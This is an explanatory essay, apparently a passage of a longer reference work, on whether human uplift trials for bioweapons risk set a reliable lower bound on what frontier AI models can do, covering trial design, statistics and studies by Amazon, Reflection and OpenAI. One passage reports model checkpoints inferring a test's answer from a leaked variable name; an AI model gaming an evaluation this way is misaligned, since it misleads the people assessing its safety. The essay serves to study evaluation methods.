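# Are pre-deployment bioweapons uplift trials a reliable lower bound on what a frontier AI model can be made to do?

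## What is a bioweapons uplift trial, and what would it mean for one to set a lower bound?

A bioweapons uplift trial is a controlled study of how much an AI model helps people do the kind of work needed to make a biological weapon. Researchers compare how well participants do with the model against how well others do with only an alternative, usually the internet. Participants do stand-in tasks, such as writing a plan or carrying out harmless laboratory procedures. Some developers of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of their day) run these trials before releasing a new model. The trials mostly test large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

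Developers and outside researchers often treat the result of an uplift trial as a lower bound on what the model can do. They reason that if ordinary participants reached a certain point with the model's help, the model can help people get at least that far, and better prompts, better tools, more practised users or further training might help them get further. How well this reasoning holds depends on what the trial measures and which capability the lower bound is meant to describe.

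### Why developers ask what difference a model makes

Biological attacks are rare. Transformer's article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, based on interviews with biosecurity researchers, cites one researcher's count of fewer than a couple of dozen in all of history. The deadliest in modern US history, a series of contaminated letters in 2001, killed five people. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs a year in biology and biomedicine, so skill alone does not lead to attacks. The skill and the motive rarely occur in the same person. Developers worry that a model could supply the skill to someone who already has the motive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that access to a powerful AI gives intelligence to people who are malicious but otherwise average, and that sooner or later one of them would use it to kill on a large scale.

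Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for focusing on biology rather than the many other crimes a general-purpose model could help with. A virus can spread far beyond its first target, which most weapons cannot do. Advances in biotechnology have also made materials and equipment cheaper and easier to get, so a lack of know-how is now a larger part of what stops an attacker. A good enough model can help a beginner in ways that websites cannot, by judging which of their conflicting claims are reliable and answering questions when a procedure goes wrong.

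Not everyone accepts the argument. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the research, concluded that the models then available posed no immediate risk, and recommended more rigorous methods for studying later ones. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) identified two objections that developers' tests had not answered. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire by doing and cannot easily put into words, and on access to well-equipped facilities. Ho and Berg thought both objections had some force but neither ruled the danger out. Too few attacks are on record to show whether ignorance is what has held attackers back, so experiments are the remaining way to settle the dispute.

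Misuse risk depends on how much a model changes what a person can do. Testing the model's knowledge doesn't measure this, because the model may know facts that anyone could find with a search engine in a minute, or have expert knowledge that a novice doesn't know how to ask for or can't use. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, therefore define uplift as the marginal increase in a non-expert's ability that is due to the model, relative to public tools alone. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Anthropic similarly says that a quiz is not enough, and that a test should involve real people and compare the model with the most accessible alternative, currently the internet.

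### Three kinds of evidence

Question-and-answer benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with a scoring method, and they test the model without a human participant. They cost little to repeat, and their scores can be compared between models and over time. Ho and Berg found that they made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Some are hard even for experts. On the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for help with laboratory procedures that have gone wrong, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Ho and Berg argue that a low score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous because real work is messier than any set of questions. By mid-2025, models were close to the maximum score on most of the public benchmarks.

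An uplift trial measures how access to a model changes people's performance on a task. Researchers assign participants, normally at random, to a treatment arm, which gets the model, or a control arm, which gets only the comparison resources. Random assignment means that the arms differ only by chance in everything except access to the model, so a large enough gap in performance is evidence that the model caused it. In one of Anthropic's designs, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control arm worked with basic internet resources, the treatment arm also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and biodefence experts graded the plans against a rubric. Other trials take place in a wet lab, a physical biology laboratory. Despite the name, some uplift studies find no improvement, as Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *RCTs & Human Uplift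 Studies*. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore prefers the neutral term "treatment effect", which can be negative if a model misleads its users.

In a red-team exercise, testers try to get harmful behaviour or dangerous assistance out of a model using whatever approach looks promising. Unlike a fixed list of questions, this lets them follow up a half-useful answer or drop a failing tactic. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that red-teaming is also used to test safeguards under attack and to look for risks that nobody had thought of. One success proves that a dangerous capability exists, but Gupta and colleagues caution that it does not show that non-experts as a population would do systematically better with the model than without it, because a red-team exercise usually has no control arm. Some studies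 fit both labels. The Forum lists one by RAND, an American research institute, as both red-teaming and a controlled trial, because its teams of would-be attackers worked with and without a model.

None of these methods measures the risk of an attack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, says this of biological evaluations in general, whether they examine a model, a complete system, its safeguards or its users (NTI, 2026). An attack also needs an attacker, materials and persistence, which a trial either holds fixed or leaves out.

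### Where trials sit before a release

A developer first trains a model on a large body of text, then post-trains it into an assistant that follows instructions. The developer then adds safeguards: training to refuse certain requests, classifiers that automatically filter inputs and outputs, and rules about who gets access. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many biological evaluations take place after post-training but before the safeguards are in place. Trial participants may therefore work with a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training that the public never sees. The aim is to measure what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards.

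A low score might mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers did not draw it out, or that a safeguard blocked the answer. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, therefore calls for developers to name the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing and the techniques the testers used. Readers need the same information to interpret the results of an uplift trial.

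Trial results inform developers' safety policies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have each published a policy that ties protections to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that require stronger safeguards or security. Anthropic's threshold for what it called AI Safety Level 3, as Ho and Berg described it in 2025, concerned models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. Because this threshold concerns what people can do with a model, a trial with people looks like the natural test. But the wording leaves a lot open. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* observes that many thresholds do not specify whether the human baseline may itself include AI assistance. A developer has to establish what a trial result means before deciding how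 to act on it.

### Uplift as a number

In a hypothetical trial, 20% of the control arm and 30% of the treatment arm complete a task. Uplift is 10 percentage points when measured as a difference, and 1.5 when measured as a risk ratio, which is the treatment arm's success rate divided by the control arm's. Two trials can have the same difference but different risk ratios. A rise from 2% to 12% is also 10 points, but the risk ratio is 6.

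A ratio can mislead in another way when a trial grades plans on a scale instead of counting successes, as many do. In the model card for Claude Opus 4 (the report that accompanies its release), Anthropic set the level of "significant additional risk" at five times an internet-only baseline of 25%. Ho and Berg calculated that this level is 125%. No model could reach it if scores stop at 100%, but the card did not state the range.

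Either number holds only for a particular population, task, comparison condition, time limit and version of the model, and changing any of these can change it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a sentence template for reporting results, with a slot for nearly all of these, and says that a claim that does not fit the template probably overreaches. The population matters particularly here. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, argues that lone actors gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, while organised groups can pool skills and equipment and so get more from the same information. States may gain little in relative terms because they start from a high level, though even a modest gain could matter more in their hands. The review recommends that evaluators report uplift for each group separately. The comparison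 condition needs as much care, and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for repeatable trials with "meaningful baselines".

### Elicitable capability and its bounds

The floor claim concerns a different quantity. Elicitation is everything that people do to bring out a model's ability: prompting, repeated attempts, tools, skilled users, further training. Any performance that anyone observes is performance under some particular elicitation, and another might have got more. Elicitable capability is the best performance on a task that any elicitation within a stated budget could get from the model:

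$$C(m, t, B) = \max_{e \in E(B)} S(m, t, e)$$

Here *m* is the version of the model, *t* is the task, and *B* is the budget of money, time, computing power, expertise and access to the model. *E(B)* is the set of all elicitation strategies that fit within that budget, and *e* is one of them. *S(m, t, e)* is the expected success rate on the task when people apply *e* to the model, and *C* is the maximum of *S* across all strategies in *E(B)*.

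The definition doesn't work without the budget, which is easy to overlook. The same model has a different elicitable capability for a lone amateur than for a state laboratory, because their budgets are very different. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests testing with as much effort as a motivated bad actor would make, but acknowledges that there is always some further way to improve a model's performance, so there is no clear point at which testing should stop.

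Nobody can observe *C* directly, because it is a maximum over strategies that include ones no one has tried. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that no principled method exists for telling whether testers have elicited a capability as well as possible. A test can at best provide a bound on *C*. A lower bound is a value that the true quantity equals or exceeds, and an upper bound is a value that it does not exceed. Barnett and Thiergart hold that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which studies how results change when a model gets more computing power per task, likewise presents its scores as a conservative lower bound that a more elaborate set-up might beat.

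In the invented trial, the treatment arm's 30% is the number to compare with *C*. The 10-point difference instead measures what access to the model added for those participants over that alternative. People also speak of a floor on uplift, but that is a separate claim and harder to establish, since a more skilled user may get more out of the model and also need it less.

A lower bound is valid if the true value is at least as high, and tight if the true value is also close to it. Suppose the best that any strategy within the budget could achieve on the task is 35%. The measured 30% is then a valid and tight lower bound, with an elicitation gap (the distance between measured performance and elicitable capability) of 5 percentage points. If the best possible is instead 90%, the 30% is still a valid lower bound, but the gap is 60 points. The trial's data could look the same in both cases. A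 developer whose policy required stronger protections at 50% might conclude from the 30% that the model fell short of the threshold, which would be right if the true value were 35% but badly wrong if it were 90%.

The bound can also be invalid, as it would be if a trial measured 30% when the best possible result was 25%. The maximum in the formula cannot be smaller than any of the values it ranges over, but a trial only estimates one of those values, and a lucky sample or lenient graders could make the estimate too high.

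Calling uplift trials a reliable lower bound therefore combines three claims that may not all be true. The first is that the bound is valid, meaning that the model can really be brought to the measured level on the task that matters. The second is that the bound is tight enough to tell a model near 35% from one near 90%. The third is that the bound lasts. A trial uses one version of a model, with the tools and habits people have at the time, while the decision it informs covers months or years of use. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that studies measure how well people use AI for a task now, when the safety question is often how well people would do a few years after launch, once they had become much better at using it.

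## How is an uplift trial with human participants designed?

Almost every design choice in an uplift trial affects the treatment arm's score, uplift, or both, and some choices raise one while lowering the other. The claim that a trial gives a lower bound depends mainly on the treatment arm's score, but developers mostly word their safety policies in terms of uplift.

Published trials seldom explain these choices in detail, so the best account of them comes from interviews. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, the latest version of a study by Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), draws on interviews with 16 people who had run uplift trials or were running them in mid-2025. Six of the 16 trials they discussed concerned biology. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the findings may fit developers' in-house trials less well. RAND's earlier *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model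 evaluations* (2025) gives guidance on uplift studies at each stage from design to documentation. It is written partly for developers whose general-purpose AI (GPAI) models fall under the evaluation rules of the EU's AI Act.

### Participants

Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they ask students, biologists or members of the public to stand in for them. These participants differ from attackers in skill, motive and persistence. Most biological trials use novices, because developers worry most about people who could make a bioweapon only with a model's help.

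Gupta and colleagues, who ran a large trial for Amazon, set both a minimum and a maximum level of knowledge. For the biological part, participants needed at least one completed college-level course in microbiology, cell biology or a related subject, because someone with no technical grounding could not act on a model's instructions. They could be studying for a life sciences degree but must not have finished one. Gupta and colleagues give two reasons for this maximum. The better one is that safety policies are concerned with people who could not otherwise pose a threat. They also argue that experts already have the ability, so including them would inflate the measured effect. But in a randomised trial, experts would be in both arms and raise both scores, and if anything they would shrink the effect because they have less to gain.

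Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial whose participants had even less relevant training. The developer recruited people who had not studied science or technology and had no education beyond undergraduate level.

More skilled participants raise the treatment arm's score. Their effect on uplift is harder to predict, because they need the model less but may get more out of it. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports that experts gained more from the model than students did, but neither gain was statistically significant, and only the experts had a version that did not refuse. A trial with novices is weak evidence of what experts could do with the same model, and the lower bound it sets will probably be low.

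### What the control arm may use

The control arm usually has access to the internet, where search engines now place AI-written summaries above their results and language models write some of the pages. McCaslin and colleagues warn that this exposes control participants to the AI help they are supposed to go without. Participants can also break the rules by using a chatbot at home, which is easier than obtaining the drug would be for a control patient in a drug trial. Both problems raise the control arm's score and lower the measured uplift, even though the model has not changed.

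Researchers could block AI summaries and chatbots. Some of the practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested enforcing the block with restricted laptops or network filtering. Others suggested an "amnesty" after the trial, in which participants can admit to cheating without penalty so that researchers can discard their data. Blocking widens the gap between the arms and isolates what AI adds, but the result then describes a world without AI search, which no attacker lives in today. Leaving the summaries on shows how much the new model adds to the tools everybody has, and that amount will shrink as free tools improve. A third option is to give the control arm a model already on the market, which usually shrinks uplift further.

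These choices don't affect the treatment arm's score, but taking away that arm's internet access does. OpenAI's treatment arm had GPT-4 in addition to the internet, while Reflection's participants had only their assigned model. Unlike a real user, they could not look up what the model got wrong or left out, which probably lowered their scores.

### The model and its safeguards

If a model refuses to answer, participants get little help from it, even if it is capable of giving more. Leaving the safeguards on therefore lowers the treatment arm's score and the measured uplift, so a trial meant to establish a lower bound is better run with a helpful-only model.

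Similarly, the tested checkpoint (a saved version of a model at one point in its training) may be weaker than the released model, because trials take time and developers often have to start them before training is complete. Access to tools can also affect the results. In its GPT-4 trial, OpenAI switched off browsing and data analysis for security reasons, and acknowledged that these tools could have made the model considerably more useful to participants.

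A commercial model may also change in the middle of a trial. Paskov and colleagues sorted the practitioners' complaints into nine challenges and judged this the only one specific to LLMs, with little precedent in medicine or economics. One interviewee, who was working on a cybersecurity study, found that a model refused many more requests after an update and that the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches all participants at once, the comparison between the arms may still be valid, but the trial then measures the effect of a product that changed along the way. If it reaches some participants before others, they have in effect received different treatments. Freezing the model version for the length of the study avoids both problems. A developer can do that easily when testing its own model, but outside researchers need the developer's cooperation.

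### Task, time, training and pay

A trial can test only a few of the many possible misuse tasks. One practitioner warned that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule it out on the others. A positive result is less limited by this, because uplift on a single pathway is enough to show that the model can help. The tasks also need to be of moderate difficulty. If nearly everyone scores zero or nearly everyone succeeds, the groups with and without the model will look alike whatever the model contributes.

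Time limits vary from hours to weeks. OpenAI allowed five hours and Amazon six for a first draft, while participants in a laboratory trial by the research group Active Site had eight weeks. An attacker might take months. Extra time should raise the treatment arm's score, but it also lets the control arm find more without help, so a model that mainly saves time will show less uplift in a long trial than in a short one. Long trials also give control participants more opportunities to cheat. The limit may not always constrain participants, since all but two of OpenAI's 100 finished in time. But people with no stake in the result may stop once they have something plausible, instead of using the remaining time to improve it.

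Training participants to use the model raises the treatment arm's score but not the control arm's, so it also raises uplift. OpenAI taught its participants how to get good answers out of a model and gave them time to practise. Without such training, a trial may measure participants' skill with the model more than the model's capabilities. In the Active Site trial, about 40% of participants never uploaded an image, according to an essay published by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models. The models could read photographs, which might have helped with experiments that had gone wrong. The practitioner from an AI company expected little uplift in a complete novice to generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed at the task after six months of learning to use it.

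Researchers can select participants for their skill with AI, train them all, or divide the skilled ones evenly between the arms. Amazon tried to do the third, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't make anyone better at using the model. The treatment arm may therefore still score well below what practised users would reach.

McCaslin and colleagues note that incentives may dramatically affect performance. Bonuses for good work make participants' determination closer to a real attacker's and should raise scores in both arms. They also give the control arm a reason to cheat, which lowers the measured uplift, so a trial that pays for results needs better monitoring than one that pays a flat fee.

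### Grading and the choice of outcome

Participants know whether they are talking to a chatbot, so researchers cannot blind them to their arm of the trial as they could with a placebo in a drug trial. Participants' expectations of AI therefore affect the result. Someone who thinks the model is brilliant may persist for longer, or may trust it when it is wrong.

Graders are easier to blind. Neither OpenAI's nor Amazon's graders knew which answers came from the treatment arm, and Amazon's facilitators also removed participants' mentions of the model from the plans. But the writing itself can still hint at which arm it came from. OpenAI found that answers from people with GPT-4 tended to be longer and to contain more relevant details. It suspected that part of the measured gain in completeness arose because people searching the internet may find details without writing them down. Most of the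 design problems so far make a model look weaker than it is, but this one can make it look stronger, so the lower bound could be too high.

The primary endpoint is the outcome that researchers name in advance as the main test of the trial. Success on a whole chain of tasks is closest to what matters, but few novices achieve it in either arm, so real differences are hard to detect. Scores for individual steps reveal smaller effects but are weaker evidence of whether anyone could finish the whole chain. The choice of endpoint can therefore determine a trial's main result. The Active Site trial found signs of help at individual steps but no significant effect on end-to-end success.

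Naming the endpoint beforehand also limits false alarms. If researchers test 20 independent outcomes at the 5% level and the model affects none of them, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Pre-registration, which means recording the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting any data, stops researchers from later picking whichever outcome suits them, such as one that shows no effect, which a developer might prefer. METR's essay also recommends registering predictions. Forecasts made before the Active Site trial showed that its result surprised most of the experts, which made the result more informative.

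### Sample size

The trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Trials near that median can have low statistical power, meaning a low probability of detecting a real effect of a given size.

In a hypothetical trial with 77 people in each arm, about the size of Active Site's (153 novices in all), 6.6% of people succeed without the model, or about five of the 77, and the true success rate with the model is 20%. The researchers use a one-sided test at the 5% level, so they look only for improvement and accept a 5% risk of reporting one when there is none.

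The average of the two rates is 13.3%. If the model made no difference and everyone succeeded at that average rate, the gap between the arms would still vary by chance, with a standard error of

$$SE_0 = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.133 \times 0.867}{77}} = 0.0547$$

A one-sided 5% test calls a gap significant when it exceeds 1.645 standard errors, which here is 1.645 × 0.0547 = 0.090, or 9 percentage points. The true gap is 20% − 6.6% = 13.4 points. Under the true rates, the observed gap varies around 13.4 points with a standard error of

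$$SE_1 = \sqrt{\frac{0.066 \times 0.934 + 0.20 \times 0.80}{77}} = 0.0537$$

The bar of 9.0 points is therefore (0.134 − 0.090) / 0.0537 = 0.82 standard errors below the expected gap. In a normal distribution, 79% of outcomes fall above that point, so the power is 79%. Power reaches the conventional 80% when the treatment rate is just over 20%, about three times the control rate. The normal approximation is rough with so few successes, and a stricter method such as Fisher's exact test would have somewhat less power.

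If the model doubles the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, the same steps give a power of 39%, so a trial of this size would miss the doubling about three times in five. Detecting it with 80% power would take roughly 250 people per arm.

A small sample doesn't bias the estimate of uplift in either direction, but it makes a finding of "no significant uplift" more likely. Significant results from small trials also tend to overstate the effect. For example, if the true gap is 6.6 points and only gaps of about 8 points or more count as significant, any significant result will be an overestimate. McCaslin and colleagues therefore recommend that developers state what a trial did and did not have the statistical power to show.

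*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study, concludes from trial runs with volunteers that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies. It recommends describing in detail how AI changes what people do, arguing that nobody currently needs a single go/no-go answer. That premise is hard to reconcile with safety policies that attach yes-or-no consequences to capability thresholds. Description is still useful for judging whether a trial result is a reliable lower bound. Unlike a success rate, watching where participants got stuck can reveal whether the model lacked the answer or the user never asked for it.

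### Amazon's Threshold Exceedance study

Amazon's trial shows how these choices combine into a decision. Gupta and colleagues listed their criteria, which they call Threshold Exceedance Criteria, and applied them to an unreleased model in all four CBRN domains. They invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered. They report 527 usable participants, although the group sizes they list add up to 531.

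The researchers gave participants a scenario, and participants typed their plans for it into an online form. Nobody carried out any of the plans. A crossover group worked for six hours with only the internet, then returned for a second, four-hour session to revise their plans with the model. A control-only group did just the first session. A treatment-only group had the model from the start and also did one session.

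This design measures how much the model helps people create a plan from scratch and how much it helps them revise one. For creating, Gupta and colleagues compared the treatment-only group with everyone who had worked without the model in the first session, which in biology meant 49 people against 90. For revising, they compared the crossover group's second drafts with its first drafts. Comparing people with themselves removes the differences in talent that make small trials noisy. But nobody revised a plan without the model, so the second comparison cannot separate the model's help from the benefit of four more hours of work, and it probably overstates the help. Adding a group that revised with only the internet would have solved this problem.

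In Amazon's trial, two technical experts and two experts on terrorist or criminal operations graded each plan without knowing which group it came from, and additional graders stepped in when they disagreed widely. They rated accuracy, completeness and the chance of success at each stage. They were to judge each stage as if the earlier ones had worked, so a participant who failed early could still score well later. OpenAI's graders instead gave no points for advanced steps when a participant had missed a preliminary one. OpenAI's method comes closer to measuring whether the whole plan would work, but it gives less credit for partial ability.

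The core criterion was "material uplift", which required at least one metric to improve by 10% or more of its range. The improvement also had to be statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. The same metric had to pass for both creating and revising plans. This is a demanding rule. Graders gave five scores per stage and four for the whole plan, so a five-stage plan would involve 29 comparisons. If the correction covered all of them, each would need a p-value below 0.0017. A model that greatly helped people write new plans but didn't help them improve existing ones would not count as giving material uplift. This could happen, since in at least one domain the effects on creating and revising were both significant but went in opposite directions.

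| Domain | Crossover group | Control-only group | Treatment-only group | Instruction rated expert-level or better | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 45 | 47 | 45 | 69% | No |
| Biological | 45 | 45 | 49 | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 43 | 42 | 35 | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 45 | 44 | 46 | 26% | No |

Only the radiological domain met the core criterion. In chemistry, the model helped participants revise the operational parts of their plans but did not measurably improve the science. Biology raised the least concern. The control arm was useful because all four domains exceeded the study's 10% threshold for expert-level instruction, so a test of the model's output alone would have flagged all of them.

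One of the supporting criteria is less convincing. Gupta and colleagues compared the graders' estimates of a plan's chance of reaching the point of release with how often known plots had got that far. Few radiological plots are recorded as succeeding, so the bar was 7% for that domain and 26% for biology. The biological plans averaged 7%, which fell short of their own bar but would have met the radiological one. This criterion also had no control arm, so a plan could have passed it without any help from the model.

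Amazon then added training examples aimed at the radiological weakness and updated its content filters. With these protections in place, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a retest, but it may still have the underlying ability that the first trial found.

The text of the study's survey of earlier work wrongly lists OpenAI's 2024 trial among those without control groups or randomisation. OpenAI randomly assigned half of its participants to an internet-only arm. The mistake could make the study's design seem newer than it is.

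### Using another model as the comparison

In Reflection's trial of its Beam model, the control group used another AI model instead of working without one. Beam is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, and Reflection wanted to know whether releasing it would increase the existing risk. Ten people used a pre-launch version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open model that was already available. They had five hours to write a laboratory plan. An outside expert scored each plan against 14 weighted indicators, using a rubric from Nemesys Insights, the consultancy whose specialists had co-written the Amazon study.

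The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but eight of the ten participants with Kimi K3 and nine of the ten with Beam scored zero. One participant with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection acknowledged that the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and called the result evidence of a slight relative safety advantage for Beam.

Even a much larger trial of this kind would measure marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what is already in circulation. Suppose that 5% of novices could complete some task with the internet alone, 40% with an existing model and 41% with a new one. A trial comparing the new model with the existing one would measure an uplift of one percentage point, while a trial comparing it with the internet alone would measure 36. If the rates were 5%, 5% and 6%, the first trial would still measure one point.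 Comparing two models therefore cannot show whether both are nearly useless or very dangerous.

Reflection's broader conclusion, that neither model offers material uplift to novices, goes further than the design allows, because the trial had no internet-only arm to measure uplift against. The many zeros do suggest that most novices made no progress with either model in five hours, but one participant with Kimi K3 evidently got quite far.

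Refusals may also have affected the comparison. In its account of the trial, Reflection does not say whether the test version of Beam still had its refusal training. In a separate benchmark, Beam declined 64.6% of high-risk biological requests and Kimi K3 declined at most 35.9%, but the two scored about the same on the Virology Capabilities Test (52% for Beam and 50.5% for Kimi K3). If refusals were active in the trial, Beam's lower score may reflect them more than a lack of ability. That would offer little reassurance about an open-weight model, because users can retrain it.

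Marginal risk is still reasonable to ask about, because an attacker who can already download Kimi K3 gains from Beam only what Beam adds. But if each new model may raise novices' success rate by up to three percentage points over the last, ten releases in a row could pass while that rate rises by 30 points. A practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem, in which a moving reference point hides a large change in absolute ability.

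A trial with both an internet-only arm and an existing-model arm would measure the new model's uplift over each. The extra arm need not add much to the cost of a large trial. The Active Site study cost $1.9 million, but according to METR's essay, most of that was fixed, and adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. Comparing trials from different years would still be difficult because people are becoming more practised with AI, so a rise in the treatment arm's score may come from better users as well as a better model. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give the old model to new participants, and the developer may have withdrawn it by then.

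## Why would a trial result be a floor rather than a ceiling?

If one way of using a model works, the model can do at least that much. If one way fails, another might still work. The case for treating a trial result as a lower bound rests on this difference. In the notation from the first section, it runs as follows:

1. Participants who applied the elicitation strategy *e₀* to model *m* on task *t* had an expected success rate of *S(m, t, e₀)*.
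2. The strategy *e₀* falls within the budget *B*, so an attacker with that budget could use it too.
3. Elicitable capability, *C(m, t, B)*, is the highest expected success rate that any strategy within the budget would achieve.
4. Therefore *C(m, t, B)* ≥ *S(m, t, e₀)*.

Premise 3 only restates a definition, so the argument fails only if premise 1 or premise 2 is false. In a hypothetical trial, participants get an hour of training and a chat window, and 30% of them complete the task. An attacker with the same model might write better prompts, connect it to other software or practise for months. If none of that helps, the attacker can still do what the participants did, so having more options cannot lower the best result the attacker can get.

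OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on what was then the company's most capable model, describes its evaluations as "a lower bound on potential capabilities". OpenAI says that further prompting or training, longer runs, new kinds of interaction, or different scaffolding (the software through which a model uses tools and works in steps) might get more out of the model. The biological tests that the card reports in detail give tasks directly to the model, with no human user, but the same reasoning applies to trials with people.

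One of the researchers who ran the Active Site trial argues in an essay for METR that trial results may be a floor. Such trials measure the combined effect of a model's maximum capability and the participants' ability to use it, so participants who are slow to learn can lower the result. Other developers may also need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. The researcher presents underestimation as only one hypothesis, though, and acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether trials over- or underestimate AI's real-world effects.

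### Why a failure doesn't set a ceiling

If a strategy succeeds 5% of the time, elicitable capability is at least 5%. To conclude that it is at most 5%, researchers would have to know that no other strategy within the budget does better, and they have not tried most strategies. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report what AI models can do, cites the evaluation group Apollo Research's observation that models which fail without tools or scaffolding often succeed with better elicitation. It concludes that a claim about capability that leaves out the elicitation is a claim about a testing configuration. A limited number of testers have limited time to find a good strategy before a release, but far more people can look for one afterwards, for as long as the model is available.

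An argument for a ceiling must therefore also assume that no strategy within the budget would do much better than those already tested. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which outlines how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities, says that testers should ideally stop only when they know of no approach that would predictably bring a large improvement. Less effort may be enough if the developer is worried only about unsophisticated attackers. Even the full effort can only support the assumption, not prove it, because somebody may discover a better technique soon after the testers stop.

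OpenAI reports figures for Astra that it calls an upper bound, but they don't limit what the model can be made to do. Astra refused many of the questions on a 60-item test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. It scored 63%, or 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal and every deliberately incomplete answer as a success. The 90% is the most Astra could have scored in that test if it had answered everything. Better prompting might have raised the score further by correcting some of the wrong answers.

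### Five ways the floor can be false

Five problems can make the floor invalid, not just low. Each either inflates the reported number or makes it a measure of something other than the capability in question.

Sampling error is the easiest to correct. Suppose that 15 of the 50 people in a treatment arm succeed. The 30% is an estimate of *S*, and the true rate may be lower if these 50 happened to do unusually well. The standard error is

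$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{50}} = 0.065$$

The one-sided 95% lower confidence limit is 0.30 − 1.645 × 0.065 = 0.19. Limits calculated this way exceed the true rate only about 5% of the time, so this trial supports a floor of 19%, not 30%. With 500 participants and the same success rate, the floor would be 27%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter standard of 0.5% for novel causal claims, which lowers the limit for 50 people to about 13%. All these figures assume that participants succeed or fail independently. McCaslin and colleagues note that participants who know each other or work in the same place may share information about the task. If one person's discovery spreads to four others, the five successes are closer to one piece of evidence than to five, and the real lower limit is below the calculated one.

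Grading errors are harder to correct, because a larger sample doesn't help. In planning trials, experts judge a written plan, but nobody tests whether it would work. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their graders' feasibility estimates were "projective rather than empirically grounded". Adding graders reduces the effect of disagreement between them but doesn't correct an error they all share. A model can also raise its scores by writing fluently or at length, which *Principles and Guidelines* lists among the threats to validity. If graders pass 30% of plans but only half of those would work, the true success rate is 15%, and a reported floor of 30% is false.

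A test without human graders can have the same problem. OpenAI retired one in which the model had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI meant to hide the fact that only one candidate was correct, but some interim checkpoints inferred it from a variable name in the test software that included "single_true". With that information, a model could score 20% by guessing, without any understanding of proteins. Astra scored zero, so the leak did not inflate its result, but a higher score would not have been a reliable floor.

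Selecting the best result also pushes the measured success rate up. Suppose a developer gives ten groups of 50 people different instructions for using a model, and the true success rate is 20% in every group. The measured rates will vary by chance, with a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. The highest of the ten will be on average about 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, so the best group will typically score around 29%. The highest measured rate therefore tends to exceed elicitable capability, which is the highest true rate. The same bias arises when researchers measure many outcomes and report the most striking one. They can remove it by retesting the winning strategy on new participants.

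If a single user can try ten times and recognise which attempt worked, the probability of at least one success in ten is a fair measure of what they can achieve. If they can't tell a good answer from a bad one, that probability overstates what they can do, because they may act on a wrong answer.

Participants' own skill is another source of error. If 30% succeed with the model and 20% succeed without it, the 30% measures people and model together. It is still a valid floor on elicitable capability as defined here, provided that the budget includes users as skilled as the participants. It is false if read as the model's success rate on its own or applied to less skilled users. In an extreme case, a small laboratory pilot that Anthropic ran in 2024, all eight participants did surprisingly well on basic procedures, including those who had only the internet, so a high score in the group with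 Claude showed very little about Claude.

Subtracting the control arm's score removes the average contribution of participants' own skill, but it leaves a net figure. An uplift of 10 points could mean that the model helped 10% of participants and harmed none, or that it helped 15% and harmed 5%. The share of people it helped is therefore at least as large as the true uplift.

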